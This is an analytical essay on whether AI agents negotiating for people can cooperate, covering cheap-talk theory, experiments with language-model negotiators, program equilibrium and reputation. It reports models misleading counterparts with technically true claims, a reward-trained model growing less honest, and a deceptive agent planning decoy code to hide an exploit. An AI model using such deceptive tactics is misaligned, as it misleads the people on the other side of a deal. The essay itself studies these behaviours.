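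As the two sides' interests move apart, talk conveys less. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and the adviser wants an estimate that is too high by *b*, the largest possible number of ranges is −½ + ½√(1 + 2/*b*), rounded up. This gives seven ranges when *b* is 0.01, two when it is 0.12, and only one when it is 0.25 or more, in which case talk conveys nothing. A similar problem arises when a buyer talks about its price limit, because it wants the seller to believe that the limit is low however high it really is.

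Current models reveal much more than this theory predicts. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave the adviser's role to eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models' messages carried 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium. The models typically reported the true figure plus their bias, instead of being vague. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, rather than to be honest, made almost no difference.

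Every such report is false, but a listener who knows the adviser's bias can subtract it, leaving the adviser with no gain. In the experiment, the listener was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's reports, so the exaggeration always failed. It might have fooled a buyer's agent dealing with an unfamiliar adviser. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many ranges the equilibrium has, those with stronger reasoning could also be vague, naming a correct range in 20 to 99 percent of their messages. So these models may become less open if someone trains or instructs them in the strategy.

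### What happens when the figures are known

If private information causes worthwhile deals to fail, agents might do better when everyone's figures are known. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested this with ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. They told every agent to maximise its own gain, and usually paired it with other copies of the same model. There were three settings, and in each the agents received one of three levels of information about the others:

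| | Least | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trading two goods** | Nothing | Which good the other agent prefers | The other agent's exact values |
| **Bargaining over one item** | Nothing | Confirmation that a profitable price exists | The other agent's exact limit |
| **Auction with three buyers and three sellers** | Nothing | Rankings of buyers by value and of sellers by cost | All exact values and costs |

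In the auctions, each agent submitted one sealed price. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint if the bid at least matched the asking price. Moving from coarse to full information lowered the total gains for nine of the ten models. With Claude Opus 5.5, gains fell from 94.6 to 64.1 percent of the maximum, and with Grok 4.7 they fell from 97.4 to 62.1 percent. With Claude Sonnet 5, they fell only from 93.6 to 92.0 percent.

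The auction still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, but trades failed because the buyers offered less than the sellers asked. Suppose a buyer values an item at $90, a seller's cost is $40, and both know this. If both name $65, neither can gain by changing its price, but the same is true if both name $50 or $80, so they can know both figures and still not know which price to choose. A buyer's agent that sees the $40 cost may try $50 while the seller's agent, seeing the $90 value, tries $80, and they lose a deal that would have gained them $50 between them. With full information, sellers in every model asked for more relative to their costs, and buyers in nine of the ten offered less relative to their values.

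When the agents traded two goods, exact values raised Claude Sonnet 5's total gains from 72.1 to 85.6 percent of the maximum but lowered GPT-6 Sol's from 97.7 to 90.8 percent. Erdogan and colleagues link such losses to "extractive" counteroffers, which raise the proposer's gain but reduce the counterpart's gain and the total.

In one of their markets, agent A has three units of X and one of Y, and values X at 5 a unit and Y at 95. Agent B has one unit of X and three of Y, and values X at 55 and Y at 45. If they swap three X for three Y, A gains 270 and B gains 30. B could instead demand all three X for one Y, which would raise its gain to 120 but cut A's to 80, reducing the total from 300 to 200. A would still be better off than with no trade, so if B knows A's exact values, it can see that A has reason to accept. If B knows only that A prefers Y to X, it can't tell whether A would gain from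 this trade, so it risks a refusal by demanding it.

In markets where B had more to gain from such demands, full information raised GPT-6 Sol's extractive counteroffers from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. B's gain rose by 11.1 percent of the maximum total, and A's fell by 22.5 percent. GPT-6 Luna also made more of these counteroffers with full information, but its total gains still rose from 68.9 to 79.0 percent because its agents found better trades. The benefit of finding trades grew with the number of goods. With ten goods, full information raised the total gains of nine models and left GPT-6 Sol's nearly unchanged.

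When agents bargained over one item, the outcome depended heavily on who could make the final offer. With only two messages, one agent named a price and the other accepted or refused. For GPT-5.1 as the seller, full information raised its average share of the gains from 68.8 to 97.3 percent when it moved first, but lowered it from 27.4 to 0.4 percent when it moved second. Longer conversations reduced the imbalance for most models, but Grok 4.7 sellers that moved first still took 98.7 percent of the gains with six messages.

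Full information could make agreement more likely but the division less equal. With four messages, it raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70 to 93.3 percent. Erdogan and colleagues scored each deal from 0, if one side took everything, to 1, for an equal split. GPT-5.1's average score fell from 0.84 to 0.24.

Openness helped most when the possible gain from a deal was small. In six-message bargaining between different models, all six pairings did better with full information when the gain was small, but the three that included GPT-5.1 did worse with it when the gain was large. This fits Chatterjee and Samuelson's game, in which private information prevents the deals with the smallest gains.

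The experiments are limited because the agents used low reasoning effort and played single games without a reputation to protect. But all six pairings of different models also did worse with full disclosure in auctions, so the harm was not confined to copies of one model.

It also mattered who received the information. In one variation, a mediator replaced direct negotiation between two agents trading goods. The mediator, another copy of the same model told to maximise the total gain, proposed a trade that both agents could accept or refuse. When it had exact values, it came close to the maximum gain for all four models tested, whereas agents negotiating directly in the same markets did better with coarse information. Agents that disclose to a trusted third party instead of to each other might therefore avoid both losing deals through secrecy and facing harder demands through openness.

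### What agents choose to disclose

Erdogan and colleagues put the true figures into the agents' prompts themselves, so their results show the effects of openness but not whether agents would choose it. Across the four models they tested with one-sided disclosure, giving exact figures only to buyers lowered the sellers' share of the gains, and giving them only to sellers raised it. This gives some reason to expect agents to be reluctant to disclose, since an agent in such an auction would want to see the other side's figures and keep its own side's hidden.

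*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) describes a game in which a sender decides what to reveal about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts. It can tell the truth about each one, say something false or leave it out, and each claim it makes slightly reduces its payoff. Only half of the facts can be checked, and the receiver can make only a few checks, each of which costs money. The receiver then estimates all of the facts. The sender wants some of those estimates to be too favourable, but it is penalised if a check exposes a false claim.

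To isolate the effect of checking, Mahmud and colleagues replayed the game between a Grok 4.1 Fast sender and a GPT-5 mini receiver under two other sets of rules. When the receiver could check nothing and claims were free, the sender exaggerated and made things up far more. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about any fact the sender mentioned, the sender almost stopped making things up, but it left out the unfavourable facts. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under these rules and least accurate when it could check nothing. This comparison rests on one pair of models, which newer ones have since replaced.

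Receivers push senders toward full disclosure only if they assume the worst about whatever a sender leaves out. The receivers in this tournament mostly guessed something close to the average. That was partly reasonable, because senders paid to make claims and might leave out a good fact to save the fee. Even so, silence was not especially profitable. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini left out the most as senders and also earned the least, though they may have been weaker senders in other ways.

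In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) studied agents that haggled over groceries and chose what to say about their own price limits. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller each sent a message and named a price, and they traded at the midpoint if the prices allowed it. Buyers' limits were always above sellers', so every pair could make a profitable deal, and at least 97.5 percent did. In some trials, one agent knew both limits and the other knew only its own.

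A separate model scored the better-informed agent's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helping the counterpart even to its own disadvantage). A score of 1 meant misleading the counterpart with technically true statements, and 2 meant withholding information without lying. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 in these trials, so the typical agent misled its counterpart rather than only withholding information.

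The agent with less information got the better deal, the opposite of what theory predicts. Buyers who did not know the seller's limit took 58 to 70 percent of the gains from trade when bargaining with sellers who knew both limits. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed agents opened with ambitious prices and the informed ones gave way, and that the informed agents' misleading claims were not credible enough to move the price.

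If this is right, hiding a limit can leave an agent worse off. Buyers took 50 to 56 percent of the gains when both agents knew both limits, but only 32 to 37 percent when the buyer knew both and the seller didn't know the buyer's. The result needs replication, though, because one sentence in the paper, contrary to its results section, swaps the two conditions in which only one agent knew both limits. If that sentence were correct, the data would confirm the theory.

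Instructions to be strategic may not make agents much more secretive. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), agents wrote private notes and public comments that their competitors could read. Telling them to act strategically widened the gap between the notes and the comments by less than one word on average. The design made it impossible to tell whether the agents were unwilling or unable to deceive.

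Training can have a larger effect. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward based only on its share of the gains. It got better prices and became less honest, although nobody had rewarded it for deceiving. When one trained model played both sides, however, its messages stayed bland, and training mainly changed the prices it demanded, which the other side sometimes could not accept.

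## Agents that can inspect each other's decision procedures

The pessimistic argument assumes that agents cannot be credibly open enough with each other to cooperate safely. The strongest counterexample is a game in which each agent is a program that reads the other's code before acting.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz set out the standard version in 2004. Two principals face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's code and then cooperates or defects. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither principal could do better by changing only its own program. The programs play only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later.

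### Programs that cooperate only with exact copies

One simple program cooperates if its counterpart's code is identical to its own, character for character, and defects otherwise. If both principals submit it, both programs cooperate and each principal gets 3. A principal who switches to any other program gets at most 1, because the code no longer matches and the counterpart defects. Neither gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium outcome. Conitzer and Oesterheld trace the idea to papers that McAfee and Howard wrote in the 1980s.

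In an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the better choice because it doesn't change what the counterpart does. But in the program game, a principal can defect only by submitting different code, and the counterpart's program responds to the difference.

This equilibrium is fragile because harmless differences between the programs have the same effect as harmful ones. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds that use AI systems to spend $10,000 each. Both value a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2 units, whoever spends it, but each values a dollar spent on cleaning up its own town at 3. If both fight global warming, each gets 40,000 units, and if both clean up their towns, each gets 30,000.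 A fund that cleans up its town while the other fights global warming gets 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000. Each fund's software would probably contain code about its own town, so the programs would never match even if both funds wanted to cooperate.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a world of programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". The principals could give their programs a list of approved counterparts, but somebody would have to compile it.

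### Programs that look for a proof

Barasz and colleagues study a more flexible program called FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof that its counterpart will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its logic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a counterpart that defects against it.

The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be consistent with their code. One might expect each to need a proof about the other's proof about its own proof, and so on, until both give up and defect.

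They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If somebody proved the statement "both programs cooperate", both searches would succeed and both programs would cooperate, so the statement would be true. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that this conditional follows from the code alone. Löb's theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. So there is a proof that both programs cooperate, and both can find it.

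The theorem seems to get something from nothing, but its proof is short:

1. Construct a sentence L that says "if L has a proof, both programs cooperate". Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves.
2. Suppose L has a proof. The system can then also prove that L has a proof, and combining this with L gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. Both programs would find that proof, so both would cooperate.
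4. Steps 2 and 3 establish that if L has a proof, both programs cooperate. That is exactly what L says, so they amount to a proof of L.
5. Since L has a proof, both programs cooperate.

The same argument does not lead two FairBots to defect, because a proof of defection would not make them defect. They defect only when they find no proof of cooperation.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program called CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection"). CUPOD looks more trusting than FairBot because it cooperates by default, but two CUPODs defect against each other, whereas two FairBots cooperate. A proof that both CUPODs defect would make both defect, and by Löb's theorem this implies that such a proof exists.

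Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, worked out what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns either program into the other, so the two must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. Each number below is the payoff to the principal who submitted the program on the left, provided the programs can search through long enough proofs:

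| | Always cooperates | Always defects | FairBot | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Always defects** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **CUPOD** | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No program earns more than 3 against FairBot, so two FairBots are in equilibrium. Unlike the copy-checking program, FairBot cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages and with some that use different systems of logic.

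FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but its principal would do better by defecting and getting 5. Barasz and colleagues therefore prefer PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its counterpart would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators, so an agent that openly cooperates with everyone would get nothing from it. Readable code therefore protects an agent only if the agent's cooperation depends on what the counterpart does.

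Critch and colleagues show that limiting the length of the proofs a program can consider can change whether it cooperates. If CUPOD can consider only proofs of up to 10 characters, it cooperates with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short. A limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be ample to find one. Their programs search for proofs by trying every possible string in alphabetical order, which would take far too long in practice, although a real system could search more efficiently.

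Some cases would remain unsettled even with unlimited computing time. Duclaux and colleagues consider a program that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD. It cooperates with FairBot, but only after searching for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD and not finding one. FairBot has to prove that this search fails, and whether such a proof fits within FairBot's length limit depends on an unsolved problem in mathematics. If the proof is too long, FairBot defects even though the other program cooperates.

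### Programs that simulate each other

A program could also predict its counterpart by running the counterpart's code. But if both programs do this, each run starts another run and neither program finishes. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this problem. With a small probability, such as 1 percent, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the counterpart's response to it and copies the result.

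When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a 1 percent chance of ending the chain, so the chain averages 100 nested runs. The last run cooperates, the run that started it copies that move, and so on back to the beginning, so both programs cooperate. A principal who submits a program that always defects gets 5 one time in a hundred and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.04 instead of 3.

This method doesn't require the two programs to have similar code or to prove anything, but it exposes the principal to a small loss because the program cooperates with a pure defector 1 percent of the time.

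### Imperfect inspection

Agents may be able to learn something about how a counterpart decides without reading all of its code. Suppose two agents inspect each other, and each cooperates unless it detects that the other will defect. Inspection detects a defector with probability *p* and never mistakes a cooperator for a defector. If both agents cooperate, each gets 3. An agent that defects instead gets 1 if it is detected and 5 if it is not, for an average of 5 − 4*p*. Cooperating therefore does at least as well on average when *p* is at least ½.

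False alarms raise this figure only slightly. If each agent also mistakes a cooperator for a defector one time in ten, *p* must be about 0.53. A larger payoff for defecting raises it much more. If the payoff for defecting on a cooperator were 21 instead of 5, inspections would have to catch 90 percent of defectors, so agents would need the best inspection for the deals in which they could gain most by cheating.

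The inspection must also reveal something about how the agent will behave. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each principal can replace its program with one that looks the same to the counterpart but acts differently, the only pure equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. For example, knowing which company made an agent doesn't help if its principal can use that company's model either to cooperate or to defect.

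In Duclaux and colleagues' model of partial transparency, a program receives probabilities for which program its counterpart might be, instead of the counterpart's code. It adds up the probabilities of the programs with which it would cooperate, and cooperates if the total reaches a set level, called its caution. A program with a caution of 0.8 cooperates if it is at least 80 percent likely to be facing one of those programs. The transparency level, from 0 to 1, is the share of the uncertainty about the counterpart's identity that the information removes.

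Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs, including FairBot, CUPOD and the two unconditional ones. The programs received information about how similarly the candidates behaved. The payoffs were 3 for defecting on a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector. Programs that earned more than average became more common. With a caution of 0.8, every population ended in mutual defection at a transparency level of 0.47 and in full cooperation at 0.48.

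At a caution of 0.5, full cooperation required a transparency level of only 0.14, or 0.07 if the information was about similarities in code instead of behaviour. At a caution of 1, it required complete transparency. Below these thresholds, populations defected, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled between more and less cooperation.

These levels measure knowledge about a counterpart's identity, so they can't be compared directly with the detection rate of one half. They also depend on every program having a list of the eight possible programs. An agent in an open market has no such list, and an unfamiliar counterpart might resemble a cooperative program without behaving like one.

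### Cooperation between similar agents

In 2023 Oesterheld and colleagues studied agents that learn only one number about each other, a measure of how similar they are. If each agent cooperates only when the number is high enough, a principal who replaces its cooperative agent with a defector makes the two agents less similar, so the counterpart defects too. This works like copy-checking but can tolerate small differences. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, with a suitable measure of similarity, such agents can reach the same cooperative outcomes as agents that read each other's full code.

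A suitable measure of similarity between agents is hard to find. A single line of code can make one of two otherwise nearly identical programs defect, and programs with little code in common may behave alike. The problem is especially serious for language models, because a few words in a prompt can change what a model does. Two agents built on the same model would share billions of weights, so an important difference in their prompts might have little effect on their measured similarity.

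Agents might cooperate because they are similar, even if none of them could change its behaviour in response to an inspection. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine an agent that faces a near-copy of itself, which will probably make the same choice as the agent. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what the agent would expect to happen on learning that it had taken that action, so it recommends cooperating. Causal decision theory counts only the action's effects, and it recommends defecting because the agent's choice does not cause the copy's. This situation could arise often because developers copy software all the time, but philosophers still disagree about which theory is right.

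Program equilibrium does not depend on that dispute. A principal who submits a different program causes the counterpart's program to respond differently, so both theories can recommend submitting the cooperative program.

### Why agents might still defect

Readable code makes cooperation possible but does not rule out mutual defection. If one principal submits a program that always defects, the other can do no better than to defect too. When transparency was complete, Duclaux and colleagues found three groups of equilibria among their eight programs: one with full cooperation, one with mutual defection, and one in which both programs cooperated with probability 11/18.

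The simulations suggest that competition would usually favour cooperation. When the eight programs could read each other's code, every randomly started population ended in full cooperation. With ten programs, 97.5 percent of populations did. FairBot can spread among defectors because it defects against them and receives the same payoff of 1 that they do, but receives 3 whenever it meets another FairBot. If inspecting a counterpart reduced its payoff by 0.1 per meeting, FairBot would outperform the defectors once it made up more than 5 percent of the population.

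Learning algorithms have had less success in reaching cooperation. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite experiments in which standard algorithms settled on mutual defection even though the agents could read each other's code. One likely reason is that the simulated populations already contained FairBot, whereas a learning algorithm has to discover conditional cooperation for itself, and a program that only partly works like FairBot may earn no more than one that always defects.

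The principals may also prefer different cooperative equilibria. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that if each principal chooses the program from the equilibrium that suits it best, the two programs may be incompatible, and both may end up worse off.

### Threats, races and selective disclosure

A principal can use readable code to make an unequal demand. Suppose the first principal publishes a program that cannot be changed, which defects 60 percent of the time against a counterpart that always cooperates with it and always defects against any other. If the second principal gives in and always cooperates, it gets 3 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, an average of 1.2. If it refuses, it gets at most 1. The second principal therefore does better by giving in, and the first then averages 4.2.

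Each principal would like to be the first to publish such a program. If both publish one at once, neither program meets the other's demand, so both defect. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo called this problem "commitment races", and Clifton has also warned of it. Kokotajlo feared that agents might rush into commitments before thinking them through, and that the resulting clashes could be disastrous. An agent might even gain by refusing to read a counterpart's code, because a threat cannot influence a program that doesn't take it into account.

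But committing first can also protect a principal. If the second principal has already submitted FairBot, the first principal gets only 1 from the unequal demand, because FairBot defects when it cannot prove that the other program will cooperate. The first principal would have got 3 by submitting FairBot too. Whether a race to commit ends badly therefore depends on whether the early commitments are demands for more than an equal share or refusals to accept less.

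DiGiovanni and Clifton proposed in 2023 that agents disclose private information conditionally. In the piano sale, the buyer's agent would reveal the buyer's $1,000 limit only to a program that had committed to revealing the seller's $400 limit and splitting the difference. Neither agent would have to reveal its limit first, and neither could use the other's limit to demand more. Conditional disclosure removes one reason for secrecy, but the limits must still be verifiable, and a principal could still commit early to taking more than half of the difference.

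An agent can manipulate a counterpart even through truthful disclosure, by choosing which commitments to reveal. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (Artemov and Prud'homme, 2026) gives an example in which player A goes left or right and player B then picks one of two outcomes. A gets 0 or 2 after going left, and 1 or 3 after going right. A is cautious and compares only the worst cases, so it goes right. B then picks its better option, which gives A 3 and B 2.

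Now suppose B truthfully announces that after a move left it would pick the outcome that gives A 2 and B 3. The worst case on the left rises from 0 to 2, so A goes left. A has a better guarantee than before but gets 2 instead of 3. In longer games where each player makes *n* two-way choices, Artemov and Prud'homme prove that B needs at most *n* such announcements to bring about any outcome that announcements can produce. With ten choices each, B needs at most ten announcements in a game with more than a million possible endings.

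If A could read B's whole program, it would see that going right led to a payoff of 3, so this manipulation would fail. But if B had committed in advance to giving A only 1 after a move right, A would go left even with full knowledge of B's program, because the program would contain a threat.

### Whether the code shows what an agent will do

All these results assume that the program a counterpart reads is the program that acts. If nothing ties the displayed code to the agent's behaviour, every defection is undetectable in the sense that Duclaux and colleagues define, and transparency changes nothing. A trusted third party could run both programs, or secure hardware could certify which program is running. Both solutions require the agents to trust the third party or the hardware instead of each other, which is easier to arrange on a shared platform than between rival states.

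Current AI agents are also hard to inspect because their behaviour comes mainly from neural networks. A counterpart with all of a network's weights could still be unable to tell from them what the agent would do in a negotiation. Duclaux and colleagues hope that mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, will help to solve this problem. In a 2023 talk, Conitzer described cooperation through transparent code as "very theoretical and probably very brittle".

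Simulating an agent might avoid the need to interpret its weights. Conitzer and Oesterheld consider a game in which player 1 can send $10 to player 2. The money triples on the way, and player 2 can return any part of the $30. In an ordinary one-off game, player 2 keeps everything, so player 1 sends nothing. But if player 1 can run a copy of player 2 first, player 2 may not know whether it is the real agent or the copy.

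Suppose player 1 runs this test with probability *s* and sends the money unless player 2 fails it. An agent that always returns $15 keeps $15. An agent that always keeps the money gets $30 if there is no test and nothing if there is one, an average of $30(1 − *s*). Returning $15 pays at least as well when *s* is at least ½. The test doesn't work if the agent can tell the copy's situation from the real one, because it can then return the money only in the test. Duclaux and colleagues make the same point about testing a program through its outputs alone.

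### Programs that language models write

Another way around unreadable weights is for a model to write an ordinary program that acts for it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can understand and write such programs. They gave models 239 programs for playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0 percent of the time with the comments and program names removed, and 84.2 percent of the time with nearly all the names in the code replaced by meaningless strings. Newer models can probably do better.

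In the main experiment, agents based on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play ten matches of ten rounds each. Before each new match, the agents could read the program their counterpart had used in the previous one. The programs could also read each other's current code during play. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran the experiment ten times with each pairing of three kinds of agent. They told some agents only to maximise their score, others to do so cooperatively and without deception, and others to mislead the counterpart when this would help.

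One game was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the other, the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player moved around a small grid and collected red and blue coins. A player earned 1 point for any coin, but the counterpart lost 2 points if the coin was the counterpart's colour. Players cooperated by collecting only coins of their own colour.

GPT-4o classified the programs by comparing each with the counterpart's previous program. The cooperative agents mostly wrote programs that defended against exploitation, and sometimes copied the counterpart's approach. The score-maximising agents mixed defences with attempts to exploit weaknesses. The deceptive agents tried exploitation most often, and were the only ones to make much use of code meant mainly to mislead. This is some evidence against assuming that agents that seek advantage will deceive, because the agents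 that aimed only for a high score attacked weaknesses but seldom disguised their code.

Deception also brought little advantage, as the deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their counterparts despite their instructions. Agents of every kind scored best against cooperative counterparts, but the cooperative agents' losses to the others were moderate.

Disclosing a program can expose a weakness, as happened in one Coin Game match. A deceptive agent read its counterpart's program and noted that it always headed for a coin by a fixed rule, with no randomness. The agent planned a program that would predict the counterpart's next move and choose the best reply, with a decoy function and misleading comments to hide the prediction step. The finished program made the prediction but included neither the decoy nor the comments, so a careful reader could have discovered what it did.

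The counterpart might have protected itself by choosing some moves at random. Agents could also reveal less, for example by proving that they will cooperate under certain conditions without showing the rest of their code. Cryptographers can prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, but their methods would be much harder to apply to a large neural network's future behaviour than to a short program.

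The experiment is a weak test of program equilibrium because the agents met repeatedly, and in repeated play tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation without access to code. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the counterpart's last move. The programs examined the counterpart's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they also became simpler and relied increasingly on variants of tit-for-tat.

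A separate test of similarity has the same limitation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents, which could not coordinate, to write programs that would cooperate with similar programs. The programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of their moves over 20-round games. After a round in which both cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But the instructions also suggested starting with cooperation and using tit-for-tat as a fallback, so similarity may have contributed little.

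Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated competition between the three kinds of Kimi-K2 agent, in which kinds with higher average scores became more common. In the Coin Game, the score-maximising agents displaced the other two kinds. The Prisoner's Dilemma had two stable outcomes, all cooperative agents or all deceptive agents, so the starting mix could determine whether deceptive agents survived.

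## Repeated dealings, reputation and knowing who the other agent is

People and firms cooperated long before anyone could read a counterpart's code, largely because they expected to deal with each other again. A party that cheats today may lose more in later dealings than it gains now.

Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight an agent puts on the next round compared with the present one. *d* is lower if the principal is impatient or if the dealings may end. If only the chance of ending matters, a *d* of 0.9 means a 90 percent chance of another round after each one, or ten rounds on average.

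An agent that defects gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. In every later round it gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. Today's value of those losses is 2*d* + 2*d*² + 2*d*³ + … = 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperating does at least as well as defecting when this sum is 2 or more, which requires *d* to be at least ½.

Repeated dealing weakens the pessimistic argument because it makes cooperation safe even between agents that hide what they know and how they decide. It does not guarantee cooperation, since two agents that expect each other to defect in every round have no reason to cooperate, and the threat of retaliation fails if both can foresee the last round. Rival sellers can also use that threat to keep prices high.

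### When a cheat may escape recognition

The calculation assumes that counterparts always recognise a cheat. Suppose instead that each time an agent cheats, they find it out with probability *s* and retaliate for ever from the next round. Otherwise they go on treating it as honest. The expected loss from cheating once is then *s* × 2*d*/(1 − *d*), while the gain is still 2. Cooperation therefore requires

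*s* ≥ (1 − *d*)/*d*.

An agent that cannot gain by cheating once cannot gain by cheating repeatedly either, because it faces the same choice each time it escapes.

| Weight on the next round (*d*) | Average number of rounds | Lowest *s* that supports cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 |

Agents that deal with each other often can cooperate even if most cheating goes unnoticed, but agents that meet only two or three times need to catch most of it.

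Unusually large deals are harder to protect from cheating. Suppose *d* is 0.9 and the payoff for defecting on a cooperator is 21 in one round instead of 5. The gain from cheating is then 18, and the later losses are also worth 18, so even if the cheater is certain to be recognized, those losses are only just enough to deter it. An agent could behave well in a hundred small deals and then cheat in a much larger one.

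If counterparts mistake an honest agent for a cheat in 5 percent of rounds, permanent retaliation will probably have ended the relationship by the fourteenth round. A milder punishment would preserve more honest relationships but deter less cheating.

The woman buying a piano will probably never deal with the same seller again, so the seller cannot punish her agent later, but other people can if they learn what it did. The "next round" is then the agent's next deal with anyone who has seen its record, and *s* depends on whether later counterparties see that record and can match it to the right agent.

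### Cheap new names

If new names are free, a cheat can discard its old one and *s* falls to zero. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick found in 2001 that cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment at first.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, for example, established agents could defect once against each newcomer, who must cooperate in that round to become established. An established agent that cheats and changes its name gains 2 now but gets 0 instead of 3 in the next round. Cheating leaves it no better off if 3*d* is at least 2, so *d* must be at least ⅔, compared with ½ when names are permanent.

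Honest newcomers have to accept the same loss in their first round. The newcomer gets 0 and the established agent gets 5, a total of 5 instead of the 6 they would have got by cooperating. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large market where players sometimes make mistakes, no other equilibrium supports much more cooperation than this one as long as new names are free. An entry fee would let established agents trust newcomers at once, but it would exclude those who expect to earn too little to cover it.

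Resnick and three colleagues ran an experiment on eBay, published in 2006, to measure how much a seller loses by being new. An established dealer sold matched sets of old postcards, some under his usual name and some under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay about 8 percent more for those sold under his usual name.

### Copies, shared models and updates

A principal can start another copy of an AI agent in seconds and give it any name. The principal can also run a thousand copies that vouch for one another, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Dues deter such a principal less than they deter a person, because a person gives up a normal round worth 3 to meet them, while the principal can have spare copies meet them in advance. If a payoff of 0 is no worse than leaving a copy idle, the principal loses nothing by doing this.

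It is also unclear what a record should be attached to. Suppose a thousand principals use the same model and one of them instructs it to lie. If counterparts blame the model, the 999 honest principals suffer too, but if they blame only the particular copy, the dishonest principal can start a new one with no record.

A developer can replace an agent's model overnight, and a principal can change its prompt even faster, without changing the agent's name. A good record may therefore be of little use to counterparts in predicting how the agent will act in the next deal.

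It is usually best to attach a record to the principal, because the principal chooses the agent's instructions and bears the loss of future business. Reputation could therefore restrain some AI agents more than it restrains people. A retailer's agents might complete a million deals a day, so the retailer has a lot of future business to lose, and written logs make it easier to prove what an agent said. Reputation should restrain such a retailer even if customers detect only a small share of its lies. It will restrain the piano buyer's agent much less, unless somebody keeps a lasting record of the buyer.

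### What agents show each other under a common standard

Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol in 2025 as an open standard that lets agents from different developers find each other and work together. Each agent publishes an "Agent Card", a file that lists its name, what it can do and how to connect to it. A stated goal in both Google's official specification and the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (Release Candidate v1.0)* is to let agents exchange information "without needing access to each other's internal state, memory, or tools".

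The project gives security and protecting intellectual property as its reasons, and IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)* adds data privacy. For example, a hotel's booking agent may have other guests' details in its memory, its instructions may have taken months to write, and a list of its internal tools could help an attacker.

The hotel would have these reasons for secrecy even if it meant to treat everyone it dealt with fairly. Firms keep customer files and internal manuals from their suppliers, and no one suspects fraud. The protocol's opacity is mostly ordinary confidentiality, so it is weak evidence that agents' owners want to exploit anyone.

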